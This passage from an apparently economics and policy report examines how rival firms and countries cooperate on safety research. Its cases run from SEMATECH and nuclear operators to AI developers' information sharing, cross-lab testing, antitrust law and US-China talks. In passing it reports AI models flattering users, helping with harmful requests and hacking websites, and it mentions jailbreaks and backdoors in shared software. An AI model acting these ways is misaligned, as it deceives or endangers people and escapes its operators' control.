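The weighted estimates agree fairly well, although the one for broad-range chip makers is not statistically significant. The unweighted estimates show little or no effect. When Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, the estimates became less precise. They concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but they had little confidence in the result.

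They also disputed what a fall in spending would mean. In the models, firms that set research budgets jointly may cut them because spillovers are low, so a fall doesn't show that the firms were saving on duplicated work. Sharing research can also raise spending. Suppose each of two firms must spend 60 on preliminary research and 50 on its own research to earn 100. Neither will start alone, because it would spend 110, but if they split the preliminary work, each spends 80 and both go ahead.

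Flamm and Wang gave most weight to what SEMATECH's members did when the government stopped paying in 1996. The members kept the consortium going and contributed more than they had before. This is good evidence that they found it worthwhile, although three firms had already left by 1993. We can infer little from their decision about the country's welfare.

### Did SEMATECH hurt its Japanese rivals?

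American chip makers recovered after SEMATECH began, and some people in the industry gave it part of the credit. Irwin and Klenow were cautious about this because, over the same period, the dollar fell, a trade agreement with Japan limited foreign competition, and microprocessors became more important than memory chips. They found that members' profits rose by 5 to 7% of sales compared with other American firms, but the estimate was smaller and less certain when they measured profit against assets. Their productivity results were too imprecise to be useful.

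Both studies compared members with American non-members and did not measure the profits or research of Japanese firms, so neither can show whether SEMATECH shifted profit from Japan, from American non-members or from neither. A study by Horrigan, described by Flamm and Wang, found some evidence that non-members' share prices also rose when the consortium announced technical progress, as one would expect if its results leaked.

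The Japanese response is clearer. Japanese chip makers' joint projects in the late 1970s helped inspire SEMATECH, which in turn influenced a new group of Japanese consortia in the mid-1990s. Governments and firms therefore copied cooperation much as they copy subsidies in the trade models, though in Motta's models copying cooperation can benefit both countries.

SEMATECH also stopped excluding foreign companies. In 1995 it decided to work with them on technology for larger silicon wafers, and in 1999 it reorganised as International SEMATECH. When Flamm and Wang wrote, five of its 13 members were foreign. An exclusive agreement may therefore be temporary, particularly when a project is expensive and all the firms buy equipment from the same suppliers.

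### Research consortia in Japan

Studies of Japan cover many consortia instead of one. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that firms that often joined government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more from it, partly because they learned from other members. At SEMATECH, by contrast, research spending fell.

Branstetter and Sakakibara, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, then asked which consortia worked best. They studied about 145 formed between 1980 and 1992, a list as close to complete as possible. Budgets ranged from 131 million to 265 billion yen at 1990 prices, averaging 9.6 billion. They counted members' patents in each consortium's technologies before, during and after the project, and where possible compared them with patents by similar firms that had not joined. They also counted patents in the United States, where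 Japanese firms tend to apply only for their more promising inventions.

Consortia did better when members had more to learn from one another and when they concentrated on basic research. They tended to do worse when members competed for the same customers, although this relationship was weaker. Both findings fit the theory that firms gain less from shared research if competition then forces them to pass the savings on to buyers.

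Members of the Japanese consortia usually competed little with one another, because the government often brought together firms that were not direct rivals. On scales from 0 to 1, the average consortium scored 0.47 for similarity between members' technologies but only 0.17 for overlap between their markets. American AI developers would probably score high on both. The Japanese evidence therefore suggests that their similar technologies would help a joint project, but that competition for the same customers would hinder it. Cooperation is more likely to work on basic safety methods than on features that each company hopes to sell.

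Patents are also an imperfect measure of what a country gains. They do not show whether prices fell, and an invention that prevents accidents may have little commercial value. Many of these consortia worked in fields where Japanese firms had a small share of world trade, so their effect on foreign rivals may have been unusually small.

### National research subsidies under foreign competition

In *International Competition and U.S. R&D Subsidies* (2010), Giammario Impullitti fitted a two-country model to the 1970s and 1980s, when foreign firms began to challenge American leadership in research. In the model, firms compete to invent better versions of each product. A foreign success takes profit from the American firm but also gives American buyers a better product. Impullitti found that stronger foreign competition raised the research subsidy that would be best for American welfare. This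 supports the argument for helping domestic firms when rivals catch up, even after counting what home consumers gain from better foreign products. The study did not measure what past subsidies achieved.

*Strategic Manpower Policy and International Trade* (Ulph and Winters, 1994) presents a model in which a research subsidy could raise national income by two and a half times the amount spent. All high-technology goods in the model are exported, so it has no domestic buyers for them.

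The large gain depends on scientists being able to move between countries. If a country has a fixed number of scientists and none can move, subsidising every high-technology industry just raises their wages. If they can move, the subsidy attracts scientists from abroad and raises the wages foreign firms must pay, so those firms do less research. Ulph and Winters conclude that a country should then encourage demand for scientists, and that training more of them would be harmful. Many of their arguments reverse when firms race for a patent that shuts out the loser.

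Leading AI researchers do move between countries, so part of this mechanism is plausible for AI. But the model omits the added danger the home country faces from abroad if the researchers it gains had been making a foreign developer's systems safer.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

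The American companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant and rate how well it is run. INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses and circulates the lessons. The ratings are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a plant's rating can affect what its owner pays for insurance.

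Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*. An accident at one plant could lead regulators to impose costs on every plant and turn the public against nuclear power, so companies protected themselves by helping badly run ones. Most also had little to lose by helping, because in 1979, when INPO was founded, American electricity companies were usually regional monopolies that did not compete for the same customers.

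INPO could also put pressure on plant owners. In 1987 the government regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO criticised the company's management directly to its board, and senior executives left the following year. Unplanned emergency shutdowns at American plants became much rarer over the next two decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and shutdowns were expensive for owners.

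The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 showed that the same reasoning applied across borders. It spread radioactive material over much of Europe and damaged the industry far beyond the Soviet Union. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and Italy then closed its plants. In 1989 operators from East and West met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which organises inspections by foreign colleagues and shares reports of accidents and near misses. American and Soviet operators both joined during the Cold War.

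The owner of the Fukushima plant belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) but had not protected the reactors against a tsunami as large as the one that caused the 2011 disaster. WANO afterwards made its reviews more frequent and extended them to cover plant design and emergency planning. Reviewers from the same industry may know enough to find mistakes in daily operation, but they can overlook a danger that the whole industry underestimates.

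### Helping a rival control its weapons

Commercial operators in rival countries can share safety lessons without strengthening each other's armies, but nuclear weapons are a harder case. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States has helped some rivals but not others to make their nuclear arsenals safer and more secure.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides saw the benefit of avoiding accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. In this report's terms, the United States deliberately increased leakage abroad because the knowledge reduced a shared hazard without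 making Soviet weapons more powerful.

Later locks were more closely integrated with the weapon, which made it harder to explain the lock without revealing details of the weapon. Ding argues that complex safety technology also requires know-how that people can't easily write down, so scientists from the two countries have to work together closely. They need enough trust to do so without exposing secrets, and a government can share more when this trust already exists.

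American and Soviet scientists met in 1988 to measure each other's nuclear tests, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, weapons laboratories in the two countries worked together to protect nuclear material from theft. The United States also supplied equipment to protect Russian warheads in transit, but it did not give China comparable help with its weapons. Contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories grew in the 1990s but broke down at the end of the decade amid American accusations of espionage.

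After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear arsenal, but not the locks that prevent unauthorized use of the weapons. American officials had legal objections to helping with the weapons, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might let the United States disable their weapons. A rival may therefore refuse safety technology offered by the leader if the rival can't check what else the technology does.

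Cooperation with China continued in less sensitive areas. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power and safety that was eager to learn from the United States. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reports on Stanford University's work with Chinese experts between 2014 and 2020 on dangers such as nuclear terrorism. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. Their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation there, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. But experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

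The effects of all this help are much harder to determine. The Soviet leadership already had strong political reasons to keep its weapons under central control and might have developed locks without American advice. Equipment and training in Russia improved the protection of material at particular sites, which is easier to observe than the prevention of a detonation. Schmidt Sciences reports that Ding has also found that China has a remarkably good safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power. This shows that a rival can adopt high safety standards, but not how much foreign help contributed.

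Safety technology can also encourage risk-taking. A government that trusts the locks on its weapons may spread those weapons more widely or keep them ready to fire, much as the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model takes more risks when its technology improves.

### Which history does AI resemble?

The chip and Japanese consortia can help predict how cooperation affects research budgets, costs and market share. They suggest that competitors can save money by sharing basic work, that exclusion is hard to maintain and that foreign competitors may copy the arrangement. Like the chip makers, AI developers compete directly and have foreign rivals close behind. However, a published safety method is available everywhere at once, whereas chip makers could delay a rival's access to equipment for months.

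Nuclear cooperation is more useful for predicting when firms will help a competitor because they fear its accidents. An AI accident could bring regulation and public distrust on every developer, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators, and a severe enough one could harm people in every country. Developers should therefore have a strong incentive to share warnings and reports of near misses.

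Other conditions were more favourable in the nuclear industry than they are in AI. American operators mostly did not compete with one another, and their reactors changed slowly enough for a lesson to stay useful for a decade. A regulator could also close a plant that ignored INPO. AI developers compete with one another and replace their products quickly, and a report about a dangerous fault may reveal to a competitor what an unreleased system can do.

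Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, are the most encouraging precedent for sharing with a rival country. But they may be a poor guide to most AI safety research, because the early locks could be separated from the weapon, whereas some AI safety work also improves capabilities. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a different lesson from the locks, that contacts between experts now may make cooperation possible later. The break between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories suggests that such contacts can end quickly.

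The choice of cases may make cooperation look better than it is. Historians write about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because it lasted, and economists study consortia that began spending money. Proposals that competitors rejected leave few records. Firms that join a consortium also tend to be good at research already, which is why Branstetter and Sakakibara looked for similar firms that had not joined.

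The nuclear cases have a further bias. INPO and WANO each began after an accident bad enough to frighten the industry but not to end it. If the first serious AI accident is much worse, developers may not get the same chance to learn from it. For weapons, the outcome that matters most is an accidental nuclear detonation, and no country has ever had one, whether or not it received American help. The record therefore cannot show how many accidents the help prevented.

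## How developers within one country cooperate on safety

Most of what American AI developers share with each other is warnings about attacks and dangerous behaviour, much as nuclear operators share reports of near misses. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined.

### The Frontier Model Forum

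The Frontier Model Forum admits companies that can build or run the most advanced models, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. Nationality is not a criterion, but all six members are American. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). By comparison, SEMATECH had about $200 million a year.

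The Forum also manages a $12 million AI Safety Fund for outside researchers, with money from its founders and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant paid for a 322-question test of how well AI models solve practical problems in virus research. The fund is the closest American developers come to paying jointly for safety research, but it is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars they have spent on data centres and other infrastructure.

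In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the agreement also covers threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and signs that a model could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

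Members share information only with each other, so the agreement increases spillovers between domestic firms without directly increasing leakage abroad. In DeCourcy's model, domestic firms then gain at the expense of foreign ones. Members also have a safety reason to keep findings secret, because a published jailbreak helps attackers until developers fix the flaw.

By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum says this helped them make their systems safer, but it gives no figures outsiders could use to check this claim. Sharing is voluntary, so a member can learn from the others while revealing little. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers. If these included a Chinese developer, American companies would give up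 some of their advantage to reduce a risk they share with it.

### Testing each other's models

The 2025 exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI went further because each company looked for faults in the other's products. They tested publicly available models and relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, partly by having an AI system play users in simulated conversations. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as planning an attack. Except for o3, every model from both companies sometimes flattered users or agreed with them when it should not have.

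OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at keeping a developer's instructions secret, but that jailbreaks worked on them more often than on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When asked factual questions without access to web search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. The OpenAI models answered more of the questions and made more mistakes.

These findings are useful to customers as well as developers, since some customers might prefer more caution and others more answers. OpenAI cautioned that the comparisons were not exact, because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

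Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees limiting tests to public models as a possible shortcoming. Testing a model before release could prevent harm as well as explain it afterwards. But it would also show a competitor what is about to be released, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, that knowledge can make developers less careful.

### Chinese developers

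China's AI Industry Alliance has its secretariat at a research academy under the industry ministry. In December 2024 it published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about risks. These promises mostly concern each company's own conduct, so they are closer to the Seoul statement than to joint research.

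Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing severe AI risks in July 2025. It resembles the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum promotes, in which a developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards. Any Chinese or American developer can use it.

Most Chinese developers also release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Both Chinese competitors and OpenAI can study a released model, so domestic spillover and leakage abroad may be nearly equal. In that case, joint budgeting by the home firms in the three-firm model always helps the foreign rival, which for China would be an American firm.

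### How safety research reaches foreign rivals

The simplest way for developers to cooperate on safety is to publish papers. In 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers against written principles. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek wrote that it had used this approach to train its V3 model, and that it considerably improved the model's performance in subjective evaluations. DeepSeek therefore improved its product with a competitor's safety research, without paying for it.

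Developers also give away tools. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a program that automatically tests how models behave in simulated conversations. Anyone can run it on their own models. Releasing a model's weights also helps, because researchers can then study how the model responds and retrain it. But they can't learn everything the developer did to make the model safe from the weights alone.

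Researchers who change employers also carry knowledge between developers, including know-how that never appears in a paper. Jan Leike led safety research at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic in 2024, which increased the spillover of safety knowledge between American developers. Yao Shunyu, who worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in 2025. He worked mainly on capabilities, but a safety researcher could also move from an American developer to a Chinese one.

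Developers can limit some of this leakage. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers, based on how dangerous the information is. Developers would publish some results, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. SEMATECH, by contrast, tried to delay foreign access to equipment.

DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI shows that at least some safety research spreads to developers abroad, but not how much spreads or whether it made Chinese systems less likely to cause a disaster. A rival may adopt the methods that please customers and ignore those that only protect other people.

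### Sharing information to stop copying

Some cooperation among American developers is aimed at Chinese rivals. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about distillation, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, which is often much cheaper than starting from scratch. Developers distill their own models, but the American companies object when others distill theirs without permission.

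OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. According to an anonymous source, American officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American AI developers billions of dollars a year in profit. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of the practice in a memo to Congress. These claims come from people with an interest in the dispute, and the method behind the estimate is not public.

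If the companies succeed, they reduce the leakage of capabilities to other countries, but not the leakage of safety research. As in the earlier pooling example, the home firms then earn more, but the country gains much less if the buyers also live there, because those buyers lose a cheaper supplier.

American developers also object to distillation on safety grounds, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. That could be true of a copy made for misuse. But a copy trained on a careful model's answers might also pick up some of its caution, so distillation could either increase or reduce the shared hazard. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that one American announcement about distillation also defended restrictions on chip exports to China. The same forum therefore serves both safety and commercial rivalry, and a Chinese developer has reason to be wary if invited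 to join.

### Why publish safety research but not capability research?

A developer may gain from a competitor's safety in a way it doesn't from a competitor's capability. If a chatbot fails at a task, the customer can try another company's, but if it blackmails someone, customers may become wary of every chatbot. Other companies would then find it hard to prove that their own chatbots would never do the same.

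Suppose three developers each have a 4% chance of a serious accident, and an accident at any one of them costs each of them 10 in lost sales and new regulation. One developer finds a method that halves the risk for any company that uses it. Keeping the method secret would bring it extra sales worth 0.3. If it publishes and the other two adopt the method, it gives up those sales but reduces its expected losses from their accidents by 2 × 2% × 10 = 0.4, so publishing is the better choice. Publishing a finding that only made its model more capable would not reduce those losses, so the developer would keep that finding secret.

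Developers that share a lot of their safety research may still spend too little on it. If a safety method costs 1 to develop and saves each of three companies 0.6 when all of them use it, no company will pay for it alone, although all three would gain by splitting the cost.

American developers' behaviour partly fits this account. Anthropic and OpenAI published the faults they found in 2025, and a year later they were working together to stop others copying their capabilities. But much safety research does affect sales. For example, training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests makes it more useful, and customers notice the difference quickly. A developer may also publish to attract researchers or impress regulators, and it may hold back a safety result that reveals what an unreleased model can do.

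Askell and colleagues gave an early account of when developers would cooperate. By cooperation they meant that each company keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, while still competing on everything else. In their model, a company that believes its rival will be careful with probability *p* should be careful itself if:

*p* × (payoff if both are careful) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if only it is careful) > *p* × (payoff if only the rival is careful) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if neither is careful)

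Suppose these four payoffs are 3, 0, 4 and 1, in the order shown. Being careless is then always the better choice, however much the company trusts its rival. If customers or courts punish carelessness enough to cut the 4 to 2, being careful is better when *p* is above one half. If a race between two careless companies also becomes less attractive, and the 1 falls to 0.5, that threshold drops to one third.

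Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that help developers cooperate on safety: trust, a large gain from being careful together, a small loss from being careful alone, a small gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a large loss if nobody is careful. They recommended joint work on research and engineering problems as one of four strategies for improving these conditions. They also warned that cooperation is harder when the leading companies are closely matched, as they are now. Their account assumes that moving first is an advantage, though they acknowledged that in some markets it is better to follow.

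### What American antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts usually apply one of two tests. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are normally illegal *per se*, which means the court doesn't consider whether the agreement did any good. For most other agreements, courts use the *rule of reason* and ask whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

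Felstead thinks that joint testing and sharing reports of accidents are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, provided the companies don't also exchange prices or release dates. An agreed pause is much riskier, because it restricts output. Felstead considers four versions of a pause that Alaga and Schuett had proposed in 2023:

| Type of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
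| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers agree to pause if a model fails a safety test | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each signs with the same auditor and pauses if anyone's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor may help to justify it |
| Legal requirement | A law makes developers pause | None |

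A good safety argument may not be enough even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who said they had to stop racing because it was dangerous would face a similar objection.

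The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge the research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the harm they caused, instead of the usual three times that amount. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research results. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict the supply of a product, so it probably wouldn't protect a pause.

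Until December 2024, companies could also consult guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had issued in 2000. These described "safety zones" within which the agencies would presume that a collaboration was lawful. One covered competitors with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered joint research when at least three other independent efforts could replace it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them out of date. Felstead doubts that the leading AI developers would have qualified for these safety zones.

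### Proposals to change the law

Felstead would let developers agree to restrict output when doing so clearly reduces risk, under a process that is public, temporary and open to review. Another proposal copies a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber attacks without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for the risks of advanced AI, which would still let the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

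The agencies could also act without Congress. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they issue new guidelines that explicitly protect safety research. The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against withdrawing the previous guidelines. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but the department may decline to state its intentions, which would leave the companies more exposed than before they asked.

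Felstead acknowledges that guidance doesn't stop customers or competitors from suing, and a new administration can change it. A broad exemption could also let firms profit by agreeing to do less research, as in the earlier models. An exemption for sharing results carries less of this risk than one for agreed limits on research or releases.

Other bills in Congress could make an antitrust exemption less important. OpenAI reportedly supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to submit new models to independent testers, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). In September 2026, three senators were also working on a bill to let the commerce secretary order safety tests before release. If a law imposes the same requirement on every developer, they don't need to agree on it among themselves. The bill by Senators Banks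 and Schiff would instead relax antitrust law for sharing information about certain threats.

### From the pacing letter to the White House accord

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

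The letter doesn't commit any company to slow down. It treats foreign developers as in the same position as American ones, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories disagreed about what should follow. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to design the arrangements before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

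On 12 September Amodei published an essay with a three-part plan for slowing down. Anthropic committed to the first part, giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support that day. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some conversations about safety, but Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

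Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies agreed to slow progress and so reduced the value of the subscriptions, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint cites the July letter as an early sign of coordination. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or exemptions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

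The plaintiffs face a legal difficulty because public statements of support are not necessarily an agreement. As Felstead notes, courts have held that competitors who merely watch and follow each other do not break Section 1. The plaintiffs' economic argument is more plausible, since customers lose if competitors agree to improve their products more slowly. But a slower pace that prevented a disaster could leave those customers better off.

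On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists four voluntary commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, set up a team to oversee this, have outsiders assess its safety practices, and give a board committee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

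The Center for AI Safety suggests that the promise of regular meetings might work as the waiver Amodei wanted. It could reassure companies that the current administration won't prosecute them for holding safety meetings. I doubt it would protect them in court, because a voluntary document doesn't change the Sherman Act or prevent private lawsuits.

The administration later met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have board committees review compliance by then. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, but each company still sets its own standards.

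### Do these steps protect the leading companies?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They are modelling it on FINRA, through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. According to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies first wanted federal oversight.

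According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents and approve auditors. Its founders have not decided whether it should test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be included in the first round of evaluations, but the standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry fear that these developers will have little say in standards that might eventually keep them out of the market.

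Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, similarly argues that calls for stricter safety could let the leading companies keep their lead by writing the rules for everyone else. The concern is reasonable, because compliance costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 5% from one that earns $100 million.

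But a voluntary slowdown by the leaders gives everyone else time to catch up. The charge therefore applies better to compulsory standards than to a pause, unless the leaders can make their competitors slow down too. Amodei's essay gives critics some reason to suspect this motive towards China, because it mentions slowing Chinese progress and widening the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

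Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and says each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). His refusal makes an effective cartel less likely, but it limits what a joint safety body can do for safety.

A standards body run only by its members may also be too weak. Askell and colleagues contrast INPO, the nuclear operators' organisation, with Responsible Care, a self-regulation scheme in the American chemical industry that is generally considered less successful. They suggest that INPO did better because a government regulator could monitor it and punish violations. Without such a regulator, an AI standards body would be more like Responsible Care.

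A more open process might satisfy some of the critics. Cohere has signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the ten signatory companies agreed to some independent testing and to common technical standards. Cohere may therefore object less to common rules than to letting its largest competitors write them.

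## Safety cooperation between rival countries

American developers can make their own systems safer by working together, but an accident with a Chinese system could still hurt Americans. China faces the same risk from American systems. To reduce this risk, the two governments have to work together and decide what each can share without strengthening its rival.

### What rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks for a government that cooperates with a rival on AI safety research. The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or it may help the rival in particular. It may also expose secrets that are not about AI. For example, researchers estimating how much damage AI-assisted hacking could do to a country's networks need to know where those networks are weak. Finally, the rival may use the cooperation to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software the two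 sides build together.

They then assess four areas of research. Two seem easier to share: verification (technical ways to check claims about an AI system or a data centre) and protocols (written procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents).

| Risk | Verification | Protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Advances capabilities in general | Usually low, though some methods may reveal unknown features of a model | Low, because they record existing knowledge |
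| Helps the rival in particular | Low if checks cover only what both sides already know | Minimal if both sides have the same knowledge |
| Exposes sensitive information | Inspectors may see a data centre's chips and security systems | Low if the protocols avoid security topics |
| Gives openings for harm | A backdoor could let a state fake compliance | No access to systems, but a state may shape standards to favour its own companies |

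Verification often confirms only what a state has declared, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To guard against backdoors, they suggest developing the verification software in public and paying people who find flaws.

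Joint infrastructure and joint testing seem harder than some other forms of cooperation, though still worth considering. A partner could misuse shared computers, and tests of whether a model can help someone make biological or nuclear weapons involve information that governments keep secret.

The two easier areas, protocols and verification, are low-risk partly because they transfer little new knowledge. The best developers on either side will learn little from a protocol that records what both sides already know, and verification does not by itself make any system safer. Both are useful mainly because they make later agreements possible.

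### Cooperation so far

American and Chinese scientists already work together. According to Bucknall and colleagues, they write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and still held that position in 2022, the last year in the study. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

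Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, which have formed an international network. In a pilot exercise in 2024, members tested one of Meta's open-weight models with software that two of them had already built. China was not a founding member, so the exercise shows little about cooperation between rivals. But the network could test Chinese open-weight models in the same way without China's permission.

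The American and Chinese governments have found cooperation difficult. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, say it failed because the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip export controls.

The United States and China tried again to discuss AI in September 2026, during trade talks. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the two sides, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to hold another exchange in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise only to "exchange views" on risks and benefits.

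A channel for explaining AI incidents could still be useful. In 2026 OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents broke into a Chinese power system, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. A quick explanation could prevent a crisis without revealing how to build anything. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would be the contact on each side.

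Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN reported that the next round would take place on 27 November. It is unclear whether it did.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a November 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The day after the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)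 reports that he gave no details.

### Sharing methods without sharing findings

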